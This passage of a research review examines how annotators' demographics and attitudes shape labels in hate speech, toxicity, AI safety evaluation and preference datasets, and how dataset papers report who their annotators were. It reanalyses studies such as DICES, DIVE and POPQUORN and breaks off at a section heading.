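In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave milder ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave harsher ratings than younger liberals. These patterns shift the overall age effect in opposite directions, so a researcher who tested only for a main effect of age could conclude that age didn't matter.

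Interactions are also easier to find by accident. In the same dataset, Hindu annotators gave lower ratings to comments with many misspellings or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues attributed this to coincidence. More Hindu annotators than usual had received those comments, and they tended to find them harmless.

To see how far such findings carry over to new people, Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's annotators into two demographically similar halves that had rated the same comments. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The researchers see this as a sign that people within a group differ a great deal. Some of the mismatch could also be noise, because an effect close to the cut-off can pass it in one half and miss it in the other even if it is equally strong in both. Either way, a dataset maker can't assume that an interaction found in one pool will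 hold in another with the same demographics.

The method is deliberately conservative, so an effect it didn't confirm may still exist. All four datasets are in English and about harmful language.

### Demographics against attitudes

The strongest results in Kumar and colleagues' dataset concern annotators' attitudes to the particular comment. Annotators rated a comment as more toxic if they thought it should be removed, and less toxic if they didn't mind seeing it. Such attitudes describe a judgement more than they explain it, because asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking whether it is toxic.

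Controlling for annotators' attitudes can hide a demographic effect. Suppose that Muslim annotators recognise an insult that others miss, want the comment removed and rate it as toxic. A regression that controls for the wish to remove the comment may show no effect of religion, because religion affects the rating through that wish. The same problem applies, less strongly, to general attitudes such as racist beliefs.

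More general attitudes offer better evidence, since annotators hold them before they see the item. One example is concern about harm to others, the characteristic that held up in both halves of D3CODE. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 values social media posts expressed. For 8 of them, including achievement and personal security, how much someone held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. Republicans were also more likely to see six of the values, such as humility and self-directed thought.

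Politics was also the strongest predictor in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections. Political ideology had an association of 0.27 with labelling a post as speculation, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Party affiliation had an association of 0.17 with the same label and 0.07 with the label "conspiracy". The test treated about 3,000 labels as independent, so its p-values may be too small.

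Together with Sap and colleagues' findings on anti-Black posts, these results suggest that a dataset maker who records only age, gender and race will miss some of the traits most closely related to the labels. But attitudes can't replace demographics in a fairness analysis. If a benchmark's labels don't reflect what most Black annotators find offensive, this affects Black users whether those annotators' judgments come from race itself, shared experience or belief.

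### Shares of the variance

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used a regression with item intercepts to estimate the share of variance in ten sets of labels that annotators' recorded characteristics explain. They compared the results with Americans' reported votes in the 2012 presidential election.

| Judgement and dataset | Characteristics recorded | Variance they explain |
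|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% |
| Social acceptability (Social-Chem-101) | Demographics | 9.7% |
| Irony (EPIC) | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% |
| Sentiment (Díaz and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% |
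| Social acceptability (NLPositionality) | Demographics | 0.5% |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% |

Annotators' characteristics explain little of the disagreement in any of these datasets, and far less than they explain of differences in how people vote. They explain three times as much of the disagreement about irony in EPIC as about offensiveness in POPQUORN, although Xu and Jurgens conclude that demographics explain labels less consistently when a task isn't socially charged. One possible reason is that EPIC's annotators came from five countries, while POPQUORN's all lived in the US.

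The model has no interaction terms, so it would miss effects like the one between age and politics. It can also pick up chance patterns. With only 262 annotators, even attributes unrelated to the ratings would explain roughly one percentage point of the variance in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, about a third of the 2.9%.

For those ratings, differences between comments explain another 29% of the variance. That leaves 68% that neither the comment nor the annotator's demographics explain. Combining this with the ρ of about 0.24 from the reanalysis gives a rough breakdown of the whole:

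- differences between comments: 29%
- annotators' demographics: 3%
- stable differences between annotators with the same demographics: 16%
- everything else, including personal reactions to particular comments and careless answers: 52%

So it matters a good deal who the annotator is, but demographics capture only about a sixth of that.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, reached a similar result with a different method. They considered only the variation between people who labelled the same item. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. Two annotators from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

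### Can demographics predict a label?

Researchers also measure the influence of demographics by giving them to a model and checking whether its predictions improve. The results of these experiments vary as much as those of the regressions.

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, obtained some of the most favourable results for demographics as a predictor of disagreement. They trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text. On one of their two datasets, which contains social media posts judged for offensiveness, the model's mean squared error was 0.086 from the text alone. Listing the demographics of all of a post's annotators together left the error at 0.086, but giving the model one annotator's demographics at a time reduced it to 0.033.

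Oddly, the same information helps a lot in one format and not at all in the other. The one-at-a-time format repeats each text once for every annotator, always with the same disagreement score. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may account for some of the gain. If copies of a text ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could also have memorized its score. Shuffling the demographics among the annotators would be a good check, because it should remove any gain that comes from demographics.

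Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran a check of this kind in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. For example, White annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but many of them are not.

Orlikowski and colleagues compared three versions of a model using 111,780 labels by 5,002 annotators from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset. The basic version had a separate output layer for each annotator, so it could learn individual habits. The second added a layer shared by everyone in a demographic group, such as all women. The third had the same group layers but assigned annotators to them at random. All three versions predicted women's labels with an F1 of about 0.62 and men's with an F1 of about 0.68. They also performed about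 equally well for groups defined by age, education or sexual orientation.

In this experiment, single demographic attributes added nothing once the model had examples of each person's own labels. Demographics might still be useful without such examples, and the experiment didn't test combinations of attributes.

*Beyond Demographics* addresses both points. In it, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), including Pei and Jurgens, combined five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict individual ratings from the text alone or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

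When the model was tested on new texts labelled by annotators it had seen in training, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no difference. When the annotators were new to the model, demographics hardly helped.

The two results make sense together if the model was using demographics to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. To test this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique with those whose combination was common. Most of the gain came from the first group, and there was no consistent gain for the second.

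Experimental results differ. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reported that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding annotators' ID numbers made predictions worse than using text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that the 2023 experiment failed because its model had too few labels from each person to train thousands of separate layers. They also object to testing one attribute at a time.

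Their own model combines seven or eight characteristics, including politics, and learns to place annotators who agree with each other close together. It reached an F1 of 0.65 on the same toxicity data, compared with 0.54 for a model with separate layers for each annotator. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.73 and 0.61, respectively.

These large gains may not come from group-level patterns. Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, so the same annotators could appear in both the training and test sets. Judging by their figures, all but one of the 2,263 test annotators in the hate speech data and about two-thirds of those in the toxicity data appeared in both. With seven or eight characteristics recorded per annotator, many would have a unique profile that the model could use to identify them.

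The comparison models were also weak. One learned only from majority votes, and the other had too few labels per annotator. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on every annotator's individual labels but given only the text.

### Individuals and averages

Wang and colleagues suggest a reason why demographics might be useful even though they barely help to predict one person's label. Suppose a model predicts the average label that n annotators will give an item. Its expected squared error is

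model error + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of individual quirks that demographics can't explain. If σ² is 0.2, the second term is 0.2 for a single annotator but only about 0.007 for an average of 30. An improvement of 0.01 in the model's error would be hard to notice in the first case and obvious in the second.

Their results mostly fit this account. They tested models on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, with and without the annotator's demographics. For models that they prompted but didn't train, adding demographics raised the F1 for individual labels only from 0.41 to 0.43 at best, while the squared error for an item's average label fell from 0.19 to 0.13. For trained models, adding demographics slightly lowered the individual F1 but cut the error for averages from 0.12 to 0.08.

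Some of this improvement may come simply from making the model's answers more varied. Demographics helped more in predicting the average for everyone than the average for a particular group, although information about groups should help most with group averages. A model given only the text will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average for an item will often be close to 0 or 1. Adding different demographic descriptions varies the answers and moves the average toward the middle, which could reduce the error even if the model had no accurate information about the groups.

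### Polarised ratings

Ratings can also split into opposing groups even when no recorded attribute explains the split. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested whether any division of the annotators could explain such polarisation, including divisions by unrecorded traits. Their measure of polarisation is 0 if an item's ratings cluster around one value and 1 if they form separate peaks of equal height.

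For each item, they searched for a group of at least three annotators whose ratings weren't polarised. In two versions of DICES, with roughly 70 to 120 annotators per item, they always found one. In Kumar and colleagues' and Sap and colleagues' datasets, with five or six annotators per item, some comments had no such group, which they call inherent polarisation.

Group membership may still have influenced how these comments were rated. Suppose two men rate a comment 1, two women rate it 5 and a non-binary annotator rates it 3. Gender explains the pattern perfectly, but every group of three contains a mixture of ratings, so the method finds polarisation but cannot attribute it to any group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that relevant groups are missing when an item has so few annotators. Based mainly on DICES, they estimate that 20 annotators per item would usually be enough to attribute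 polarisation reliably.

They then compared polarisation within real demographic groups with polarisation in random groups of the same size. They report significant differences for race in three of the four datasets and for gender in two (Sap and colleagues' dataset and the larger version of DICES). Most of the differences are small, and the significance test is too lenient. It compares the real group with the average of the random groups, so generating more random groups can make even a trivial difference significant.

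The direction of the results is also unclear. According to the paper's formula, a positive score means that a group's members are more divided among themselves than a random group would be, but the paper interprets it as disagreement between the group and everyone else. The findings are therefore some evidence that race and gender are related to polarisation, but they can't show which groups oppose each other.

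### Which measure matters for fairness?

The average group difference matters most for a benchmark's fairness because majority voting magnifies it. Even a weak influence on individual labels can almost completely determine the gold label. In the example where 40% of group A and 60% of group B call a comment toxic, group membership explains only 4% of the variance. But the gold label will be "toxic" 32% of the time if five annotators from group A vote, and 68% of the time if five from group B do. With 101 annotators from one group, the figures are about 2% and 98%.

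Explained variance shows how much disagreement would remain if every annotator came from the same group, which is nearly all of it. This is useful for understanding why annotators disagree, and it is a good reason not to treat one Black or one female annotator as representative of a whole group. But it is little help in predicting whether a pool of mostly White annotators would produce different gold labels from a mixed one.

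How well demographics predict labels matters when a developer wants a model to replace annotators missing from the pool. Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 results suggest caution, since almost nothing their model learned from demographics carried over to new people. Accurate predictions of a group's average would be enough for some purposes, but a developer would have to check them against labels from real members of that group.

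An average over the whole dataset can hide unfairness to a group, as the opposite age patterns among liberals and conservatives show. Researchers need to compare groups on the items where a difference would do harm, such as comments about the group itself. Those comparisons use only part of the data, so they need more annotators from the group. A non-significant result from a handful of people is weak evidence that the groups agree. In POPQUORN, the confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators includes half a point on a five-point scale, which is enough to change the gold label of many borderline comments.

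## How does annotator background affect safety evaluations and alignment data?

AI developers rely on human judgement at four points in safety work:

- People label a model's outputs as harmful or harmless, and the share they call harmful becomes the model's failure rate.
- People say which of two replies they prefer, and developers train the model to give replies more like the preferred ones.
- People label the test set for a content filter, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or outputs.
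- People check a sample of the labels from an LLM judge (an LLM that takes the place of a human annotator) before developers let it label everything else.

If annotators miss one kind of harm, a model can look safer than it is. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 provocative prompts to two chatbots. Chatbot A gives 60 replies that anyone would recognise as harmful, and 40 more containing an insult that only members of the insulted group recognise. Chatbot B gives 80 obviously harmful replies and no coded insults. An annotator pool with no members of that group will report failure rates of 6% for A and 8% for B, so A looks safer. With annotators who recognise the insult, A's rate is 10% and B's is still 8%. If the first pool's labels were used to test a content filter, the filter could let all 40 coded insults through and still get a perfect score for catching harm.

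Annotators can also flag too much. If they label harmless replies in African American English as harmful, training on those labels will teach the chatbot to avoid the dialect or refuse requests written in it. The developer may never notice, because a test set labelled by the same pool will count those refusals as correct.

### Chatbot conversations with 104 annotators each

Most safety datasets have three to five annotators per item, which is too few to compare groups on a single item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more annotators per item. Its items are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 60 to 70 people in the US and India rated each of 990 conversations, and in the other, 123 people in the US all rated the same 350. An annotator's overall rating was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16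 questions on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation.

The researchers removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The removals barely changed the balance between Black, White and Asian annotators, but 14 of the 19 were men. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) lists unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as one of the warning signs. The researchers inspected each flagged annotator's answers before removing anyone, but treating disagreement as a warning sign can still remove some sincere minority views from a dataset.

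Homan and colleagues describe one conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. Majority voting within each group would widen the gap.

Even with 104 annotators, the estimate for each racial group is rough. Of these, 23 were Black and 25 were White, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap is probably larger than usual.

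DICES also has labels from Google's in-house safety experts for the 350 conversations. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. They labelled 30% "unsafe" that the crowd labelled "safe", and 4% "safe" that the crowd labelled "unsafe". The chatbot's failure rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's.

The crowd didn't necessarily miss 30% of the harm. The experts oversee safety evaluations and write the rating guidelines, which cover things many users wouldn't consider dangerous, such as a chatbot endorsing a brand. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of demographics, because the experts differed from the crowd in training and role as well.

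### Combinations of race, gender and age

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES, which contain 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations in total. Their model included a random intercept for each annotator and each conversation, which avoids the main weakness of the original POPQUORN analysis. They also included interactions between race and each of gender, age and education to test whether, for example, the gap between men and women differed by race.

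The published tables report odds ratios, but the model was a probit, and the conversion used in them isn't valid for probit coefficients. The coefficients are easier to understand as percentages. If men in every racial group called 10% of conversations unsafe, the model's estimates would imply rates of about 15% for White women, 28% for South Asian women and 4% for East Asian women.

The East Asian result is better supported than the South Asian one. Homan and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to calculate 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. The interval for the difference between the East Asian and White gender gaps excludes zero. The South Asian interval includes zero, although under the model, there is a 94% probability that the South Asian gap is more positive than the White one.

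Homan and colleagues conclude that race has strong effects in combination with other attributes but no clear effect alone. Their simpler model, which had no interactions, doesn't support the second claim. In it, South Asian and Indigenous annotators gave clearly more unsafe ratings than White annotators, and East Asian annotators gave clearly fewer. The claim seems to come from reading the race coefficients in the larger model as overall effects, but in a model with interactions, those coefficients describe only the baseline case, here college-educated men in the first round of data collection.

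Some of the South Asian effect could also reflect differences between people living in India and people living in the US, rather than ethnicity. Two of the three rounds recruited annotators in both countries, but the models had no term for country.

On average, younger annotators rated more conversations unsafe than older annotators did. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the paper's coefficients and discussion both support this direction.) However, 67% of the oldest group rated the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest. A developer who relied on the average effect would wrongly expect an older pool to be more lenient about this conversation.

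The most striking estimates are for Indigenous annotators. As the experts' rating of a conversation's harm rose from "benign" to "extreme", the estimated chance of an unsafe rating rose from 20% to 53% among Indigenous annotators, but by only 11 percentage points among White annotators. There were only ten Indigenous annotators, from groups as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans, so the result is a poor basis for predicting how other people from these groups would rate. It is still a good reason to recruit more of them.

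These effects are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that single attributes explain very little of the variation in DICES. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that adding interactions hardly improved their model's predictions. A gap between groups can still change a failure rate, just as it can change a gold label.

### AI-generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. The prompts come from a public challenge to find harmless-looking requests that produce harmful images. For instance, "a group of typical scientists" could produce a stereotype.

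The 637 annotators came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each annotator rated about 50 pairs, and each pair got about 32 ratings. Annotators rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it.

| Annotators | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
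| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Age made almost no difference, with averages between 0.96 and 0.97 for harm to self. The gender gap and the gap between Black and White annotators were both less than half as large when people judged harm to others than when they judged harm to themselves. A dataset maker can therefore change how much annotators' backgrounds affect the labels by changing whose reaction they ask about.

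Rastogi and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. Their tests adjusted for the image's topic and the annotator's other attributes, but apparently not for each person giving about 50 ratings. The larger gaps would probably remain significant after that correction. Even if annotators' personal averages had a standard deviation of a full point, which is a lot when the overall average is about 1, the gap of 0.43 between Black and White annotators would be more than three standard errors, and the gender gap would be nearly three. The age differences are too small to remain significant.

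Recruitment limits how far these averages apply. All the annotators lived in the US or UK, had at least a technical or community college education, and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. People who find such images most upsetting are less likely to sign up. The group names are also imprecise, since "East Asian" included people who identified as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" included Southeast Asians.

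Rastogi and colleagues also argue that narrower groups are more cohesive than broad ones. They divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black annotators scored 1.12 overall, Black millennials 1.29 and Black members of Gen Z 1.38. But the two Black age groups were the only ones of 31 combinations whose results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and several combinations scored well below 1. Agreement was also low in absolute terms, at 0.33 among Black Gen Z annotators, so a single annotator could not represent that group.

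To see how the annotator pool could change a safety evaluation, the researchers simulated pairs of panels, with five annotators from one group on the first and five from outside it on the second. They counted the images that the first panel would usually flag and the second would usually pass. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, which covers hate and stereotypes, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel passed. White panels passed 17 that non-White panels flagged.

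These counts are less certain than the 100 repetitions of the simulation suggest. Each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so repeated draws of five mostly reuse the same people and can't show how another six Black annotators would have rated the images.

### What trained safety annotators missed

Before DIVE, five annotators trained in safety policy had labelled each image, and by majority vote they called 24% unsafe. Of two automatic filters, LlavaGuard flagged 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. The trained annotators and both filters all passed 307 of the 450 images in the bias category (68%), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. When Rastogi and colleagues used the diverse pool's most common rating as the standard, the trained annotators and both filters had high miss rates on bias.

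The true miss rate is hard to judge because the selection of images exaggerated it. The researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier annotators. For 366 of the 1,000 images, the person who submitted the image to the challenge had called it unsafe, while all five trained annotators had called it safe. The original collection had mostly clearer cases, and 44% of it was unanimously rated unsafe, compared with about 6% of DIVE. The standard was also sensitive because it used the higher of each annotator's two harm ratings.

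The researchers had no demographic data on the trained annotators, so they say they cannot separate the effect of knowing the policy from the effect of background. If the trained annotators approved a stereotyped picture of Mexican men, they may have followed a rule that allowed it, which would call for a different rule, or they may not have noticed the stereotype, which would call for different annotators.

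### Preference data

Preference comparisons influence a model more directly than safety labels, because developers train on them. A common method is to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The usual formula says that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose 70% of group A prefers reply 1 to reply 2, but only 20% of group B does. In a pool that is 80% group A, 60% of annotators will choose reply 1 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), so it gets the higher score. In an evenly mixed pool, only 45% will choose it, so reply 2 scores higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies for everyone. Annotators who chose the lower-scoring reply narrow the gap between the scores, but the chatbot usually doesn't give people who share their preference a different answer.

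Early annotator pools were small. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, about 40 contractors wrote and compared replies. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers' labels. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, about three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data can't be used to tell whether a second annotator would have chosen differently.

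This survey undermines the common assumption that early alignment data simply reflected American views, but it doesn't show that the data reflected Filipino or Bangladeshi views. The contractors followed OpenAI's instructions and had passed a test based on its researchers' judgements, so the researchers' views probably mattered more than one would infer from the survey's numbers.

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, a 2024 dataset, to widen the pool of annotators. It linked survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to their ratings of replies in about 8,000 live conversations with 21 models. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary, ratings varied substantially by culture, age, gender and personal values. Participants held their own conversations, which makes the ratings realistic but harder to compare. If older people rate replies lower, for example, they may have stricter standards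 or may have asked about topics that the models handled badly.

A wider pool of annotators achieves little if the replies they compare reflect the same values. Suppose someone asks whether to move abroad for work, and both replies stress personal fulfilment. An annotator who would put duty to parents first can only pick the better-written reply, so the reward model gets no information about that value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) makes this argument about standard ways of collecting preferences, and finds that they can't teach a model certain preferences. Its dataset, Meta's Community Alignment, offers annotators more varied replies and contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

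*Cultivating Pluralism* treats the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and doesn't recommend that models satisfy every preference. This leaves open who decides which preferences a model should follow.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It then changed parts of the document. This is closer to consulting people on the annotation guidelines than to recruiting a broader pool of annotators. As with Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive approach, people can challenge a published rule. But OpenAI still chose the participants and questions, and decided which disagreements should lead to a change.

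### Whose judgements do LLM judges reproduce?

LLM judges are cheap, and they spare people from reading abuse or looking at violent images. But they could reproduce the views of one group while seeming neutral, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

The most reassuring result comes from *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), which used regressions to test whether an annotator's gender, race or education predicted agreement with LLM labels. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, with three versions of each prompt. The study compared each LLM label with each individual annotator's label.

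Brown and colleagues found some significant differences in how closely three LLMs agreed with annotators from different demographic groups, but no group had consistently higher agreement. The LLMs agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness ratings in POPQUORN, and more with non-White annotators on toxicity ratings in NLPositionality. Within a dataset, all three LLMs usually agreed more with the same group, so Brown and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the tasks or annotator pools more than from the LLMs.

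The differences were also small. The paper reports them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. These appear to be converted regression coefficients. If so, an LLM that agreed with one group 70% of the time would agree with the other between about 67% and 74% of the time. Disagreement among the human annotators was a far stronger predictor, partly because no label can match most annotators when they are split.

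Brown and colleagues go too far, at least for safety work, in concluding that underrepresenting particular groups is not a substantial concern. First, they compared White annotators with everyone else, so opposite patterns among Black and Asian annotators could have cancelled out. Second, an LLM can agree equally often with two groups but make opposite errors by their standards. Suppose group A calls 20 of 100 comments toxic, and group B calls the same 20 and another 20 toxic. An LLM that flags the shared 20 and half of the others will agree with each group on 90% of comments. Its only errors by group A's standard are 10 false alarms, while its only errors by group B's are 10 missed harms.

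*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download, on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. It compared their answers with the full spread of labels from each group instead of a single gold label. When not told whom to represent, the LLMs tended to match White, college-educated annotators best.

The two results are more similar than the conclusions drawn from them. In Brown and colleagues' study, LLMs' ratings of offensiveness and politeness were also closer to those of White annotators, but they dispute that the pattern is large or general. Differences in group size could also exaggerate the pattern, as may have happened when Pei and Jurgens compared each racial group's ratings with the original Reddit labels. Comparing equal numbers of annotators from each group would remove this effect.

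A third result comes from law, where courts often ask what a reasonable person would do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's judgements of reasonableness across 25 questions. The models' answers were consistently but only modestly closer to those of some demographic groups than others. The paper stresses that the pattern held across thousands of model-person pairings, but these aren't independent because they reuse the same models and people.

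### Asking an LLM to answer as someone else

If an LLM judge favours one group's views, a developer might prompt it to answer as a member of another. Rastogi and colleagues tried this on DIVE with a small version of Gemma, Google's open model. Without demographic information, the model's scores barely correlated with people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match). Naming a gender, age group and ethnicity in the prompt raised the correlation to 0.23.

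The improvement may come entirely from a clearer rating scale, not the demographic information. The published prompt with demographic information defines 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The prompt without it gives only the range, 0 to 4, without specifying which end means harmful. A fair comparison would define the scale in both prompts. Even the higher correlation is too weak for the model to replace real annotators.

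Mohammadi and colleagues tested the same idea on sexism labels, using GPT-4o, two Llama models and a smaller OpenAI model. They described annotators to the models by gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, in 56 combinations. The descriptions often did not bring the models' labels closer to people's, and sometimes made them worse. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics hardly helped a trained model predict new annotators' labels.

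### The people who check the judge

Annotators still influence an evaluation after an LLM judge replaces them, because developers usually decide whether to trust the judge by comparing its labels with human ones. If the people who supplied those human labels missed the coded insults in the chatbot example, a judge that also missed them would look accurate, while a judge that caught them would appear to be raising false alarms.

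Human checks of LLM judges are often small. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which tests LLMs for stereotyping, used GPT-5.4-mini as its judge for three tasks. Two of the researchers labelled 150 responses, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It is safer to conclude that the judge applied the categories much as these two people did than to conclude, as the paper does, that the judge was not a significant source of error. The researchers also ran 200 responses through the judge twice, and its stereotype labels matched 94% of the time, but this test would not detect a stereotype that the judge always overlooked.

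For *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 720 responses and agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on 98.8% of them (kappa 0.98). The researcher couldn't see the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses. The paper acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and calls for several independent annotators. It also compares the judge with one from another company, which helps to detect quirks of a single model, though two LLMs trained on similar text could still miss the same problems.

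*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human labels on 1,994 answers to questions from six benchmarks. Three expert annotators labelled each answer. All the annotators were in North America, which the paper names as a possible source of cultural bias. This may matter little for factual questions, but a developer who chose a toxicity judge in the same way would be selecting the one closest to the views of this pool of annotators.

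Small samples make the problem worse, because harms that only some groups recognise may also be rare. A harm that occurs in 2% of responses would appear about three times in a random sample of 150. A judge that missed all three would lose only two percentage points of measured accuracy, or none if the people checking it also missed them.

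## What do datasets disclose about their annotators today?

Dataset makers usually publish little about their annotators, and outsiders have no other way to learn who they were. This matters because whether a pool of annotators could have overlooked a coded insult, for example, depends on who was in it. Most papers give the number of items and a broad description of the annotators, such as crowdworkers or experts. In recent NLP research, fewer than one annotation task in ten is reported with the annotators' ages or genders.

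### An early count

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, looked for details about annotators in 164 machine learning papers that used data from Twitter. For 74 of these papers, the researchers had collected new labels from people. A research scientist and a team of undergraduates read the papers and discussed their disagreements. Of the 74 papers:

- 24% gave no indication of who the annotators were.
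- 45% didn't give the number of annotators.
- 47% had no information about the annotators' instructions.
- 85% had no information about training.

Eleven papers used crowdworkers, and none mentioned pay. The 24% figure is generous to the papers, because Geiger and colleagues counted "we labeled" as disclosing that a paper's authors did the labelling. But most of the papers came from a preprint repository and some had never passed peer review, so published research may have been better documented. The questions didn't cover annotators' age, gender or nationality.

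### How the 2026 audit worked

The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues was much larger and did cover demographics. It counts annotation tasks instead of papers, where a task is one set of annotators following the same instructions on the same data. It does this because one paper may describe in detail the crowdworkers who labelled comments but barely mention the experts who graded a model's output.

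The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six NLP conferences and journals for 34 terms, such as "annotator", "human evaluation" and "MTurk". They found 1,995 papers from 2018 to 2025, of which 1,603 contained at least one usable task. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to process the full text of each paper and record 26 fields for each of the 2,667 tasks it found.

To check Gemini, twelve academics, from professors to master's students, filled in the same form for 72 tasks in 41 other papers. At least two people read each paper and settled their differences by discussion or with a third reader. Gemini matched their final answers 79.9% of the time and their individual answers 74.8% of the time. Pairs of readers had matched each other 79.2% of the time before discussion. Gemini was therefore about as reliable as one careful person, which is a modest standard because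 papers often describe their annotators vaguely.

The check was also somewhat easier than the real job. The researchers started with 61 papers and dropped 20 in which they couldn't agree on the number of tasks or found too many complicated tasks. The main comparison covers only 64 of the 72 tasks, presumably because Gemini missed or merged the others.

Gemini matched the readers on 97% of tasks for age and for gender, but on only 80% for education. It matched them on 100% for political orientation, but this means little because none of the papers in the check reported it.

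Even with a 3% error rate, Gemini's false detections can't explain the later rise in age reporting to 7.3% unless they were far more common in newer papers. Gemini found ages in only 0.8% of the tasks from 2018 to 2021, so it can't have wrongly detected them in more than 0.8% of those tasks.

### The reporting score

Kunilovskaya and colleagues summarise each task's documentation with a score between 0 and 1:

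score = attributes reported / attributes that apply

Ten attributes apply to every task, including the number of annotators, their education and their pay. Others depend on the task. For example, inter-annotator agreement doesn't apply if each item had only one annotator. Five demographic attributes (age, gender, country of birth, country of residence and political orientation) apply only to tasks about subjective or socially charged language, such as hate speech.

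This rule makes scores hard to compare across topics. A translation paper that reports 10 of 15 applicable attributes scores 0.67. A hate speech paper that reports the same 10, and no demographics, would score 0.50 because 20 attributes apply to it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues find that papers on socially charged language don't have systematically better reporting overall. Part of the reason may be that they are scored on more attributes.

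The score also weights every attribute equally, so a paper gains as much from reporting the number of items, which most papers already do, as from reporting the annotators' ages.

### What the keyword search may have missed

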